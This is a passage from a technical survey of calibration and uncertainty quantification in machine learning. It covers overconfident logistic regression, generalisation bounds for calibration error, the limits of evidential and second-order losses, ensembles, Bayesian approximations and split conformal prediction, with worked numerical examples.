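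The theorem describes a limit, but simulations with only 100 inputs match it closely. Bai and colleagues varied d/n from 0.01 to 0.25 and found overconfidence throughout, with average curves almost identical to the predicted ones. They also fitted logistic regression to 25,000 small photographs from five classes of the standard CIFAR-10 collection. Each image has 3,072 inputs, which are neither normal nor independent. The model was overconfident on the true labels and more so on artificial labels that the researchers generated from a fitted logistic model, so a wrong model class can't explain the overconfidence on the artificial labels.

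Overconfidence isn't universal, however. The researchers replaced the sigmoid with other S-shaped functions, and adapted the loss so that the true weights still had the lowest population loss. Wherever such a function bends downwards above 50%, as the sigmoid always does, the model is overconfident for small d/n. To get the opposite result, they constructed a function that first bends upwards:

1/2 + (z − sin z)/(4π) for z between −2π and 2π, with values of 0 below that range and 1 above it.

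Where the curve bends upwards, variation in the true logits raises the average probability instead of lowering it. In simulations, the resulting model was underconfident only for forecasts between 50% and 51%. No function of this kind can produce underconfidence everywhere, because it has to flatten out before it reaches 1.

A penalty on the length of the weights would generally reduce the calibration error if it shortened ŵ without turning it much further from w*. The best penalty for accuracy need not be the best for calibration, and Berta and colleagues compute how the calibration and refinement errors each change with the penalty in a similar model. *Optimal and Provable Calibration in High-Dimensional Binary Classification* (2025) proves that adding noise to the logits can also calibrate the forecasts in this regime, and that a wider angle between ŵ and w* requires more noise. In the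 example above, averaging the sigmoid over logits with mean 1.46 and standard deviation 0.5 turns the 90% forecast into the correct 80%.

### Separable data and weights that grow without limit

With at least as many independent inputs as training cases, some weighted sum of the inputs separates the two classes in the training sample perfectly, even if the outcomes are partly random. The training loss then has no minimum. If the current weights give every training case a logit of 2 in favour of its actual outcome, the cross-entropy is 0.127 per case. Doubling the weights reduces it to 0.018, and doubling them again to 0.0003. The weights grow without limit, and almost every forecast approaches 0% or 100%.

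Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyse gradient descent in this case in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. As training continues, the direction of the weights approaches the one that separates the classes by the widest margin, while their length and the population cross-entropy grow without bound. They prove that the calibration error, which they define as the average squared difference between forecast and true probability, stays above a positive constant. This measure is stricter than calibration, since a calibrated constant forecast can have a positive error. But the limiting model is also miscalibrated in the ordinary sense, because its confidence is 100% while noise in the outcomes keeps its accuracy below 100%.

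If gradient descent stops at the right time, its forecasts instead approach the true probabilities as the sample grows, whenever the logistic model is correct and the inputs are normally distributed. The right time is when the training loss has fallen to about the loss of the true weights (or of the most important part of them). Nobody knows that loss in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't provide a way to find it.

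Stopping early has a similar effect to L₂ regularisation, a penalty on the squared length of the weights. Wu and colleagues compare the weights after t steps of size η with the weights that minimise the training loss plus 1/(2ηt) times their squared length. The angle between the two is at most 45 degrees, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of the other. This is a loose match for calibration, since a 30-degree turn and 30% excess length made a difference of ten percentage points in the example above. However, the researchers' bounds for early stopping can also be adapted to penalised training.

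### From training error to population error

These results concern one kind of model and assume that it is correct. Futami and Nitanda (2025), in *Uniform convergence of the smooth calibration error*, prove a bound that needs neither assumption. The smooth calibration error (smCE) has a training version, which replaces the population average in its definition with the average over the training sample. With probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of sample, every model f in the class satisfies

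smCE(f) ≤ training smCE(f) + C₁ · R · (ln 2n)² + C₂/√n + √(2 ln(3/δ)/n),

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the paper does not specify.

R is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit noise. Each case gets a random sign, +1 or −1, and we find the model whose forecasts have the largest average product with the signs. R is the average of this maximum over many draws of the signs. It is zero for a class with one model and about 0.4/√n for the class of all constant forecasts. If the class can produce any pattern of forecasts on the sample, the best model forecasts 1 for every plus and 0 for every minus, so R is 0.5.

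A guarantee needs some allowance for complexity because training chooses the model after looking at the sample, and a model that memorises the sample, like the one in the first section, has zero training error. The allowance covers only the gap between training error and population error, so a guarantee of low population error also requires low training error. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes, for a related bound, that the two errors can be close for every model in a class and still be large for all of them.

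Futami and Nitanda control the training error using the functional gradient, which lists how the loss changes with the model's output on each training case. For cross-entropy and logits, each entry is the forecast minus the outcome. The logit version of the training smCE is therefore the largest average product of the negative gradient and a bounded, gradually changing function of the logit. If this largest average is zero, the model is calibrated on the training sample.

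Gradient boosting fits this analysis well because each round adds a simple component to the model that lines up with the negative gradient. For boosted decision trees, the lowest training error among the first T rounds is at most a constant times 1/(T + 2), with no assumption that the classes are separable. But each tree must be allowed a depth of at least the number of input variables. The complexity term grows with the square root of the number of leaves, which can double with each level of depth. With 20 input variables, a tree may have about a million leaves, so the bound needs far more than a million cases. Even with one input variable and a million cases, the complexity term would be 1.13 if its constant were 1. Futami and Nitanda acknowledge that shallow trees often give well-calibrated forecasts in practice, which their theorem doesn't explain.

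More recent work on boosting aims at multicalibration, which requires calibration within many overlapping groups at once. *On the Convergence of Multicalibration Gradient Boosting* (2026) proves that, if each round comes close enough to the best available component, the gap between successive predictions shrinks at a rate of 1/√T over T rounds, which drives the multicalibration error on the training data to zero. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) removes assumptions that an earlier guarantee for a similar algorithm made about the components.

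Kernel boosting uses smooth functions instead of trees. A kernel measures how similar two inputs are, and a kernel method forecasts from a weighted sum of the similarities between a new input and the training inputs. The guarantee assumes that some function of limited size separates the two classes in the training sample by a margin of at least γ. The training error then falls as 1/(γ√T) for a fixed step size, while the complexity term grows as √T. The theorem requires a sample of order 1/(γ²ε⁴), up to logarithmic factors, to bring both the smooth calibration error and the share of wrong answers below ε, so halving ε takes 16 times as much data.

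A similar result holds for neural networks with one hidden layer. If the layer is wide enough and the step size small enough, gradient descent on the network behaves much like kernel boosting with a particular kernel. One choice of width and step size reduces the required sample size to order 1/ε². But the result assumes that only the hidden layer is trained, with the output weights fixed, and it again assumes a margin.

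The margin assumption greatly limits what these results can show about calibration. The proofs for kernels and networks bound the training smCE by the average absolute difference between forecast and outcome. That average is small only if the model assigns nearly 100% probability to the observed outcome for almost every training example. A perfectly calibrated forecast of 70% has an average difference of 0.42, so this method cannot show that it is well calibrated.

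Perfectly separating a noisy sample does not help either. If the outcomes are coin flips, the margin γ can be no larger than the best average product of the model's outputs with random signs, which is of order 1/√n. The required sample size is proportional to 1/γ², so it grows at least as fast as n and the guarantee never takes effect. The theorems therefore cover problems where the inputs nearly determine the answer, but calibration matters most when the answer is uncertain. Futami and Nitanda call the assumption strong and list weakening it as future work.

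### A bound for training with a penalty

Fujisawa and Futami (2025), in *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error*, avoid the margin assumption. Their training method minimises the average squared loss on the sample plus λ‖f‖², where the norm ‖f‖ measures how large and how rough the function f is. If the class satisfies the composition assumption and no model in it has a norm above 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ

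smCE(f) ≤ √(λ + optimisation error) + 6R + √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

The optimisation error is the amount by which the penalised training loss of f exceeds the minimum, so training need not reach the minimum. The square root comes from applying the previous section's argument for structural risk minimisation to the training sample, with the optimisation error added to λ. The term 6R accounts for the difference between the sample and the population, as in the bound of Futami and Nitanda, but with an explicit constant and no logarithms. The last term allows for the chance of an unrepresentative sample.

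One step of the proof assumes that a post-processed model obeys the same limit on the norm as the original, but an admissible post-processing can double every forecast below 50%, which can double the norm. The published constants are therefore somewhat too small, and allowing for a doubled norm would change the square root to √(3λ + optimisation error) and increase the complexity term.

The composition assumption holds for the Laplace kernel, e^(−|x − x'|), with one input. Functions in the kernel's class need a slope whose square has a finite integral, and an admissible post-processing at most doubles the slope, so the result stays in the class. With more inputs, the Laplace kernel requires more smoothness (two derivatives for three inputs, for example), and a post-processing with a sharp corner removes that smoothness. The assumption fails for the Gaussian kernel even with one input, because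 all its functions are infinitely smooth. As stated, the theorem for several inputs covers every post-processing, which is wrong because one that changes nothing stays in the class, but the proof supports the weaker claim that some post-processings leave it.

Without the composition assumption, Fujisawa and Futami obtain a guarantee for any universal kernel, meaning one whose functions can approximate every continuous function. Examples are the Gaussian kernel and the Laplace kernel with several inputs. However, the part of the bound that depends on the sample shrinks only as n^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as much data instead of four times. This guarantee also applies only to the exact minimiser of the penalised loss.

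### How large the bounds are

For the Laplace kernel with one input, R is at most (3αΛ + 2)/√n, where α is the limit on the norm and Λ is the largest value of the kernel. Setting both to 1 gives a complexity term of 30/√n. The table also uses a λ of 0.01, an optimisation error of 0.01 and a 5% chance of failure.

| Part of the bound | n = 10,000 | n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty and optimisation error, √0.02 | 0.141 | 0.141 |
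| Complexity, 30/√n | 0.300 | 0.030 |
| Unlucky sample | 0.012 | 0.001 |
| Total | 0.45 | 0.17 |

A model that always forecasts 50% has a smooth calibration error of at most 0.5 without any training. With 10,000 cases, the theorem's bound is barely lower. A constant forecast equal to the event's frequency in the sample does much better: by a standard inequality, its error is below 0.014 with 95% probability. More data would not bring the table's total under 0.141 unless λ and the optimisation error also shrank.

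The table also assumes that the norm is at most 1. In practice the penalty has to limit the norm, and a λ of 0.01 guarantees only that it is at most 10. With this limit, Fujisawa and Futami's version of the bound is about 3.2 at 10,000 cases and 0.44 at a million. The slower guarantee for universal kernels gives about 1.4 and 0.46. Both bounds are uninformative at 10,000 cases because the smooth calibration error can never exceed 1.

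A larger λ lowers the complexity term but raises the square root. Even with the best λ and no optimisation error, the one-input bound is about 0.35 at a million cases, and reducing it to 0.05 would take more than two billion cases. Penalised kernel methods may still be well calibrated, because an upper bound can be far above the actual error.

Experiments by Fujisawa and Futami agree with the direction of the theory. On artificial data with one input variable, the measured error fell as the sample grew. For kernel methods trained on squared loss, the error was lowest at an intermediate λ, as the trade-off predicts. With cross-entropy and an extremely large λ, the error approached zero because the model made the same forecast for every input.

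The restriction to one input matters less for recalibration, because a recalibration function takes only the original model's output. The researchers trained small neural networks on driving scenes and on images of tissue, then recalibrated them with kernel methods. The smooth calibration error fell as they used more held-out cases. The theorem applies to recalibration regardless of how the original model was trained, provided that the recalibration data are independent of the training data.

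### What the bounds imply for deep networks

None of these guarantees covers a deep network trained in the usual way. A network of fixed size does not strictly satisfy the composition assumption. Weight decay, the usual regulariser, penalises the network's parameters rather than a norm of the function they produce. The optimisation error is unknown because nobody knows the lowest possible training loss.

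Complexity is the largest obstacle. If a network can fit any set of labels on its training sample, R is close to 0.5 and the term 6R is about 3. The bound is the same whether the network has memorised the sample or learned a real pattern, because it depends on which labels the class could fit. Held-out cases avoid this problem. Futami and Nitanda note that the smooth calibration error on n held-out cases is within order 1/√n of the population value, with no complexity term for the class.

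Futami and Fujisawa (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives*, replace the complexity of the class with a property of the actual training. In their setup, there are n pairs of cases, and a coin flip decides which member of each pair the model trains on. Let I be the information about the flips that someone who knows all the cases gains from seeing the model's forecasts for both members of every pair. The expected difference between the multicalibration error on the unused cases and on the training cases is at most √(8I/n). The smooth calibration error is the special case with a single group and test functions of bounded slope.

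If the forecasts reveal nothing about the flips, the expected difference is zero, however many models the class contains. If a network memorises its sample, its forecasts may reveal every flip, in which case I/n is ln 2 and the bound is 2.35, which is again uninformative. The bound guarantees an expected difference of at most 0.05 only if the forecasts reveal less than 0.05% of the information in the flips. The result can therefore give different bounds for two training runs of the same network, unlike a bound based on R. But it does not show whether the error on the training cases is small, and applying it to a particular network requires an estimate of how much the forecasts reveal.

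## Theory: why a loss cannot simply teach a model what it does not know

Second-order prediction is meant to distinguish a 50% forecast that reflects randomness from one that reflects ignorance. The model outputs a distribution over probabilities instead of a single probability, and the spread is supposed to show epistemic uncertainty.

For two possible answers, the usual choice is the Beta distribution, which has two positive parameters, a and b. Its mean, a/(a + b), serves as the forecast. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) both have a mean of 70%, but their standard deviations are 14 and 1.4 percentage points. The Dirichlet distribution extends this to more answers, with one parameter for each. Evidential deep learning trains a single network to output these parameters by minimising a loss, which takes much less computation than training many networks and comparing them. However, the training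 data contain only inputs and outcomes, not the correct spread, so the spread the network learns depends on how the loss treats it.

### A spread set by the penalty

For a case with outcome y, the usual loss for a second-order prediction Q is

E[L(θ, y)] + λ · KL(Q, uniform), with θ drawn from Q.

L is an ordinary proper loss, such as squared loss or cross-entropy. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far Q is from the uniform distribution, where every probability is equally likely. The weight λ sets how strongly the loss pulls Q towards the uniform distribution.

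The pull is necessary because the first term always favours certainty. For squared loss and a mean of m,

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + variance of Q,

so any spread simply adds to the loss. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, prove that the same happens with every convex loss, including cross-entropy. They ask two things of a second-order loss: the expected uncertainty should fall as the sample grows, and Q should close in on the true probability in the limit. Without the penalty, the best Q is a single point at any sample size. After three heads in four tosses, it puts all its weight on 75%, exactly as it would after three million heads in four million.

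With the penalty, λ decides the spread. Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, derive the exact minimum for cross-entropy. For a coin that lands heads with frequency q, it is

Beta(1 + q/λ, 1 + (1 − q)/λ).

After updating on N tosses with the same frequency of heads, a Bayesian who started from the uniform distribution has the posterior distribution Beta(1 + qN, 1 + (1 − q)N). The loss therefore produces the same spread as this posterior would have after 1/λ tosses, however many tosses there actually were. For a coin that lands heads half the time, the standard deviations in percentage points are as follows.

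| Tosses seen | Bayesian posterior | Loss with λ = 0 | Loss with λ = 0.01 | Loss with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 100 | 4.9 | 0 | 4.9 | 25 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 25 |

Shen and colleagues found the same pattern in image classifiers. As they enlarged the training sample, accuracy rose but the reported epistemic uncertainty hardly changed. The reported aleatoric uncertainty, which should be a property of the data, varied with λ.

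The formula from Shen and colleagues also corrects part of the earlier theory. Bengs and colleagues had claimed that the loss fails when λ is too large or too small. Shen and colleagues point out that both proofs take the entropy of a single point to be zero, when it is minus infinity, and that the claim about small λ no longer holds once this is corrected. The claim about large λ becomes stronger, because Q keeps some spread for every positive λ, even with unlimited data.

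The 2022 simulations of a fair coin seem to contradict this, because the spread shrank with more data. But the reported entropies depend almost entirely on N/λ. For example, the entropy is 6.53 bits both for 100 tosses with λ = 0.1 and for 10,000 tosses with λ = 10. Applying the penalty once to the whole sample instead of once to each toss would produce this pattern, since it amounts to dividing λ by N.

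In the coin example, setting λ = 1/N gives exactly the Bayesian posterior. Bengs and colleagues consider letting λ fall with the sample size, but object that someone outside the model then controls its uncertainty. A single value of λ also can't give the right spread for every input when some inputs have many similar training examples and others have few. For example, a model trained on a million X-rays may have seen thousands like one new scan and only two like another.

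Some methods average over Q first and then apply the loss to the mean. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) show in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* that the spread is then arbitrary unless a penalty fixes it. Beta(7, 3) and Beta(700, 300) have the same mean and so the same loss, and chance factors such as the random starting weights determine which one training finds. In 40 training runs on the same 1,000 cases, the fitted parameters varied widely. When the loss was applied before averaging, with no penalty, the parameters were still growing after 15,000 passes through the data, as expected if the loss is lowest when Q is concentrated on a single point.

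### One outcome reveals only the mean

These failures leave open whether a better loss would work. In *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) ask whether any loss can do for second-order predictions what proper losses do for ordinary ones.

Suppose a forecaster's real belief is the distribution Q, and the forecaster reports R. A second-order loss L₂(R, y) compares the report with the outcome. By the forecaster's own lights, the expected loss is

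S(R, Q) = E[L₂(R, Y)], with p drawn from Q and Y then drawn with probability p.

Bengs and colleagues call S a second-order scoring rule. It is proper if reporting R = Q always gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if no other report does equally well.

Now take a coin and two beliefs about it. Anna is certain that the coin is fair. Ben thinks it has either two heads or two tails, with equal probability. Both expect heads on the next toss with probability 50%, so for any report R, both compute the same expected loss:

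½ L₂(R, heads) + ½ L₂(R, tails).

If the loss were strictly proper, Anna and Ben would each expect a lower loss from reporting their own belief than from reporting the other's. This is impossible because they rank all reports identically. The argument applies to any loss computed from a report and one outcome. With y coded as 0 or 1, the outcome's distribution depends only on the mean of Q, so no such loss can separate beliefs with the same mean. Using a million different inputs, with one outcome each, does not help if the loss scores each case separately.

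The published theorem concerns propriety in the weaker sense. For classification, Bengs and colleagues state that the scoring rule cannot be proper if the loss meets either of the following conditions.

1. The loss is almost continuous in the report, and one report has a lower loss than another at outcome y exactly when its mean gives y a higher probability.
2. For some outcome y, there are reports R and R′ such that R′ has the lower loss at y although its mean gives y a lower probability. In addition, if we take each report's loss at every other outcome minus its loss at y, and add up these differences, the total for R′ is no larger than the total for R.

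With two possible outcomes, the second condition implies that R′ has a lower loss than R for both outcomes, so a forecaster minimising the loss would not report R even if they believed it. Penalties that pull towards the uniform distribution create such cases because they raise the loss of very concentrated reports. A similar theorem covers numerical outcomes, and the loss used in deep evidential regression, a well-known method, meets that theorem's second condition.

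The first condition is a problem, at least as the January 2023 preprint states it, because a proper loss can meet it. With two outcomes, the squared distance between the outcome and the mean of the report is continuous and ranks reports as the condition requires. It is also proper, since reporting the true belief minimises it. But it ignores spread, so Ben incurs no extra loss by giving Anna's report. The impossibility result still holds for strictly proper losses, which are the ones that would teach a model about spread.

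Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that their two conditions do not cover every loss, and they conclude that "there seems to be no" loss that can teach a model what it does not know. They attribute the failure to the loss comparing a distribution over probabilities with an outcome, when learning such a distribution would require a sample of probabilities. Each input has only one true probability, so in their view no such sample can exist, and learning the distribution has to be Bayesian and start from a prior.

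Shen and colleagues reply that the 2023 result applies only to losses that score a report against an outcome. If someone first constructs a sensible target distribution, for example from many trained models, a network can learn to match it. This seems right for methods that build such a target, but the 2023 result still applies to the usual evidential loss, which is a function of the report and one outcome.

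### Why the spread can still flag unfamiliar inputs

Evidential methods still do well on some tests, especially at detecting inputs unlike the training data. Jürgens and colleagues attribute this to the tests, which use only the ranking of the spreads. A classifier trained on animals and vehicles can flag a photograph of a house number if it assigns that photograph a larger spread than a photograph of a cat, even if both spreads are wrong by a factor of ten.

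Jürgens and colleagues measured how far the uncertainty estimates of evidential networks can be from the correct size. Their training inputs were numbers between 0 and 0.5, and the true probability of the event rose from 50% to 90% and fell back again. As a reference, they drew 100 fresh training sets from the same source, trained an ordinary network on each, and recorded how much the forecasts varied. This is a reasonable standard for uncertainty due to limited data, although it depends on the architecture and the optimiser and can be computed exactly only in a simulation. The evidential networks did not match it at 100, 500 or 1,000 training cases. Without the penalty, their uncertainty bands were far too narrow. The penalty widened the bands, but they still differed substantially from the reference, most of all between 0.5 and 1, where there were no training data. They call the penalty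 an "uncertainty budget" because λ fixes the total uncertainty over the training cases.

Shen and colleagues go further and argue that these methods in effect detect unfamiliar inputs. With ten classes and λ = 0.0001, the loss pushes the sum of the Dirichlet parameters towards 10,010 on familiar images. Some methods also train on unfamiliar images, for which the target sum is 10. Another family of detectors, based on an "energy" computed from a classifier's outputs, learns almost the same contrast without reference to epistemic uncertainty.

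In their experiments with CIFAR-10 and four sets of unfamiliar images, detection improved as λ fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. But tuning λ for detection also changes the reported epistemic uncertainty by orders of magnitude, even though the model has seen no additional images. A good detection score is therefore evidence about how well the uncertainty ranks the kinds of unfamiliar input tested, but hardly any evidence about whether its size is right. The loss doesn't guarantee even the ranking unless training includes unfamiliar inputs, because the formula for the minimum applies only where there are training data.

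Some researchers accept this and use the method as a heuristic. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which estimates the relevance of search results from users' clicks, acknowledges that its training does not converge on an appropriate shape for the distribution. It uses an entropy penalty and early stopping to prevent collapse.

### Two labels for the same input

Anna and Ben disagree about one thing that data could reveal. If someone tosses the coin twice, Anna expects two heads with probability 25%, whereas Ben expects it with probability 50%. In general, if Q has mean m,

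probability of two heads = m² + variance of Q.

Pairs of outcomes therefore reveal the variance, which single outcomes cannot.

Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues (2024) build a theory on this in *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration*. In their example, a model looks at many X-rays and gives each patient a 50% chance of needing a cast. The scans may all be ambiguous, or half may clearly show that a cast is needed and half that it is not, with the model unable to tell them apart. With one label per scan, the two situations look the same. If two doctors label each scan independently, they disagree half the time on ambiguous scans and never on clear ones.

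A predictor is higher-order calibrated if, among all inputs that receive the same predicted distribution, the true probabilities follow that distribution. Its estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is then correct on average over those inputs. This requires no assumption about the data, and the definition applies to any second-order predictor, however it was trained.

The first section described a predictor that forecasts 50% for every input, although half of the inputs have a 90% chance of the event and half have a 10% chance. With two labels per input, both are positive in ½ × 0.81 + ½ × 0.01 = 41% of cases. Subtracting 0.5² leaves a variance of 0.16, which is the part of the squared loss that came from merging the two kinds of input. The remaining 0.09 is aleatoric.

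With k labels for each input, one can estimate the first k moments of the distribution of true probabilities (the averages of p, p² and so on). Ahdritz and colleagues prove that a predictor that matches the k-label data approaches full higher-order calibration at a rate of 1/√k. Two labels are enough to split the uncertainty if it is measured with squared loss. The data their recalibration procedure needs grow as the number of possible answers to the power k, which is a factor of 10,000 for ten answers and four labels. *The Minimax Rate of Perturbed Second-Order Calibration* (2026) studies the two-label case for a predictor that outputs a mean and a variance, with noise added to the predictor.

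Collecting repeated labels for each input is the cleanest way around the impossibility result, because it changes the data rather than the loss. But many important problems don't allow it. As Ahdritz and colleagues note, a patient's health outcome happens only once. Where repeated labels exist, they must be independent draws from the true probabilities. Two doctors who learned the same mistaken rule will agree too often, and the procedure will then report too much epistemic uncertainty and too little aleatoric uncertainty. Their opinions also measure what doctors would say, which may differ from whether the bone needed a cast.

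The variance of 0.16 is epistemic in the sense that it describes differences between inputs the predictor treats alike. It would remain 0.16 even after a billion labelled pairs if the predictor still could not separate the two kinds of input. By then, the variation between networks trained on different samples, which Jürgens and colleagues use as their reference, would have almost vanished.

### What disagreement in an ensemble measures

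An ensemble is a group of models trained on the same problem, and the disagreement between its members is another candidate measure of epistemic uncertainty. This approach needs no second-order loss, since each member can minimise cross-entropy as usual. Shen and colleagues construct the missing target by training several classifiers on random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the distribution of the classifiers' forecasts. The network's estimate of epistemic uncertainty did shrink with more data, and the network detected unfamiliar images better than the usual evidential methods, particularly on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. The drawback is the compute needed to train all the classifiers.

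How much the members of an ensemble disagree still depends on how they are trained. Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, observe that members disagree more when each is trained on a different resample of the data than when all are trained on the full set. Batch size, learning rate and weight decay also affect disagreement, and engineers usually choose these for accuracy.

Their remedy fits two constants on held-out data. The temperature c₁ divides every member's logits, and c₂ multiplies each member's distance from the average logit. Suppose two members give an event logits of 1 and 3, or 73% and 95%, for an average forecast of 84%. Setting c₂ = 2 moves the logits to 0 and 4, and the average forecast drops to 74%. If both members have a logit of 2, the forecast stays at 88%. Ordinary temperature scaling of the average forecast cannot adjust for disagreement in this way, because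 it changes every 84% forecast by the same amount, whether or not the members agree. In tests on text classification, the method reduced cross-entropy by up to 15% compared with leading alternatives.

*CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025) does the same for numerical predictions, with separate multipliers for the width due to noise and the width due to disagreement. Over 17 datasets, its intervals were on average 28.3% and 17.5% narrower than those of two methods that each calibrate only one kind of uncertainty, at the same target coverage.

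These are useful improvements to the total uncertainty. It is harder to tell whether they also split it correctly, because the problem in the Anna and Ben example applies here too. JUCAL chooses its constants by the cross-entropy of the average forecast, so an ensemble whose members all predict 50% scores the same as one whose members are evenly divided between 0% and 100%. Held-out labels constrain c₂ only through its effect on that average. If the members' disagreement is a poor guide to error on new kinds of input, fitting a constant on familiar inputs will not reveal the problem.

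### Bayesian posteriors when the model is wrong

Bayesian methods put a prior distribution on the model's parameters and update it with the data. The resulting posterior gives a distribution over forecasts for every input without a second-order loss.

If the true parameters are drawn from the prior and the data are then generated from the model, the posterior is calibrated by definition, since it is the conditional probability given the data. Over many such draws, 95% intervals contain the true value 95% of the time. Ahdritz and colleagues trace a second guarantee, for large samples, to Doob's theorem: if the class of models contains the truth and the computation is feasible, the posterior concentrates around the true probabilities as the sample grows. They add that in practice it is often very difficult or impossible to test whether the class contains the truth, or to do exact inference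 in a flexible class.

When a Bayesian model's assumptions are wrong, its uncertainty estimates can be badly wrong too. Take again the inputs with true probabilities of 90% and 10%, and a model that assumes one probability for all of them. After 10,000 cases, half of them positive, its 95% interval runs from about 49% to 51%. Every true probability is 40 points from the estimate of 50%, and more data only narrow the interval. The forecast of 50% remains calibrated on average, but the second-order statement that almost no epistemic uncertainty is left is false. Two labels per input would expose the error, since both would be positive in 41% of cases instead of the 25% that the model implies.

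Intervals can also be wrong when their centre is right. Suppose a model estimates an average from n measurements, with the noise's standard deviation set to 1 when it is really 2. The 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96/√n, but the estimate's actual standard deviation is 2/√n, so the interval contains the true average only 67% of the time. Collecting more measurements does not change this, because both quantities shrink at the same rate.

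Practitioners cannot compute exact posteriors for neural networks, so they approximate them, which adds an error separate from any error in the model. A common method, variational inference, uses the closest member of a simpler family, often one that treats the parameters as independent. If two weights have a normal posterior with equal variances and a correlation of 0.9, the best independent approximation gives each weight only 1 − 0.9² = 19% of its true variance. A nominal 95% interval for either weight then has a posterior probability of 61%. The same approximation makes the standard deviation of the weights' sum too small by a factor of about three, but makes that of their difference 38% too large. Whether a forecast is overconfident therefore depends on how it combines the weights.

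In Bayesian terms, ensembles are another way to approximate the posterior. Heiss and colleagues conclude that neither ensembles nor Bayesian networks with an unknown or wrong prior are guaranteed to be calibrated, and that both need to be checked against held-out data.

### Networks that predict a mean and a variance

A more modest goal is to predict only the noise. For a numerical outcome y, a network can output a mean μ and a variance v for each input, and training can minimise the negative logarithm of the Gaussian likelihood, which up to a constant is

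½ ln v + (y − μ)²/(2v).

This is a reasonable loss in theory. For each input, its expected value is lowest at the true mean and the true variance, even if the noise is not Gaussian. (Turning the two numbers into a 95% interval does require the shape of the noise.) The trouble comes from how gradient descent gets there. The derivatives are

with respect to μ: −(y − μ)/v

with respect to v: 1/(2v) − (y − μ)²/(2v²).

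Suppose the data have almost no noise, and partway through training the predicted mean μ is off by 0.1 in one region of inputs and by 3 in another. The loss has zero derivative with respect to the predicted variance v when v = (y − μ)², so the variances settle near 0.01 and 9. The derivative with respect to μ then has size 0.1/0.01 = 10 in the region that the network already fits well and 3/9 = 0.33 in the region that it fits badly, which makes it 30 times larger where the error is smaller. If the loss were half the squared error, the sizes would be 0.1 and 3, and the derivative would be 30 times larger where the error is larger.

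The network can therefore leave the difficult region almost unfitted for a long time, and its own error there is then counted as noise. A user would read a standard deviation of 3 as irreducible (aleatoric) uncertainty, although a better fit would remove nearly all of it. The opposite failure occurs if the network memorises the training sample. The squared error is then zero, which leaves only the ½ ln v term. That term falls without limit as v shrinks, so training pushes the predicted noise toward zero however noisy the outcomes are.

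Fitting the predictions and the noise separately avoids the first of these problems. Azizi and colleagues first fit the predictions, then fit the noise to the residuals, the differences between outcomes and predictions. They argue that if the noise model badly underfits, the worst result is usually a constant noise level, which is often tolerable. Memorisation still makes the training residuals too small, so the widths need rescaling on cases the model has not seen.

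## Theory: prediction sets that tolerate any training but not any data

Conformal prediction, which Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed in the early 2000s, outputs sets or intervals with guaranteed coverage. It can do this by rescaling a model's intervals on cases the model has not seen. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook, describes the technique as needing no assumptions about the model and only minimal ones about the data. The main assumption is that the calibration and test cases are exchangeable, which is often false in deployment.

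### The algorithm and its proof

The most widely used version is split conformal prediction, which *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes in a few steps.

1. Train a model in any way, and keep n labelled cases out of the training.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is high when the answer y fits the model's output for x badly. For a classifier, the score can be one minus the probability that the model gives y. For a numerical prediction, it can be the distance between y and the prediction.
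3. Compute the score of the true answer in each of the n held-out cases.
4. For a target coverage of 1 − α, use the kth smallest score as the threshold, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up. If k is larger than n, the threshold is infinite.
5. For a new input, output every answer whose score is at or below the threshold.

The proof assumes only that the n calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable. If no two of their scores are equal, the score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to n + 1. The set contains the true answer exactly when this rank is at most k, which has probability k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α. Ties can only raise the coverage.

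This argument holds however the model was trained, as long as the calibration cases played no part in training. The training may have used an improper loss, stopped far from the minimum or memorised the sample. Full conformal prediction, which also trains on the calibration cases, requires an algorithm that treats all cases symmetrically, and it retrains the model for every candidate answer.

Bad training makes the sets large. The memorising model in the first section assigned 100% probability to the wrong answer in 42% of fresh cases. On 100 calibration cases, about 42 scores would be 1 and the rest 0, so the threshold for 90% coverage would be 1. Every set would then contain both answers, which satisfies the guarantee but makes the sets useless.

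### An example with 100 calibration cases

With 100 calibration cases and a target of 90%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 90.9, so the threshold is the 91st smallest score. If that score is 0.83, the set contains every diagnosis that the model gives a probability of at least 17%, and a patient with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% gets a set of two. The average coverage is 91/101, or 90.1%.

That average is over many calibration sets, whereas a hospital would normally calibrate once and keep the threshold. Angelopoulos and Bates, crediting Vovk, give the distribution of coverage across calibration sets for independent cases without ties. Here it is Beta(91, 10), with a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points. About 45% of calibration sets give a true coverage below 90%, and about one in 18 gives coverage below 85%. With 1,000 cases the standard deviation falls to 0.9 points, and Angelopoulos and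 Bates consider that many cases enough for most purposes.

### Coverage on average and coverage for each input

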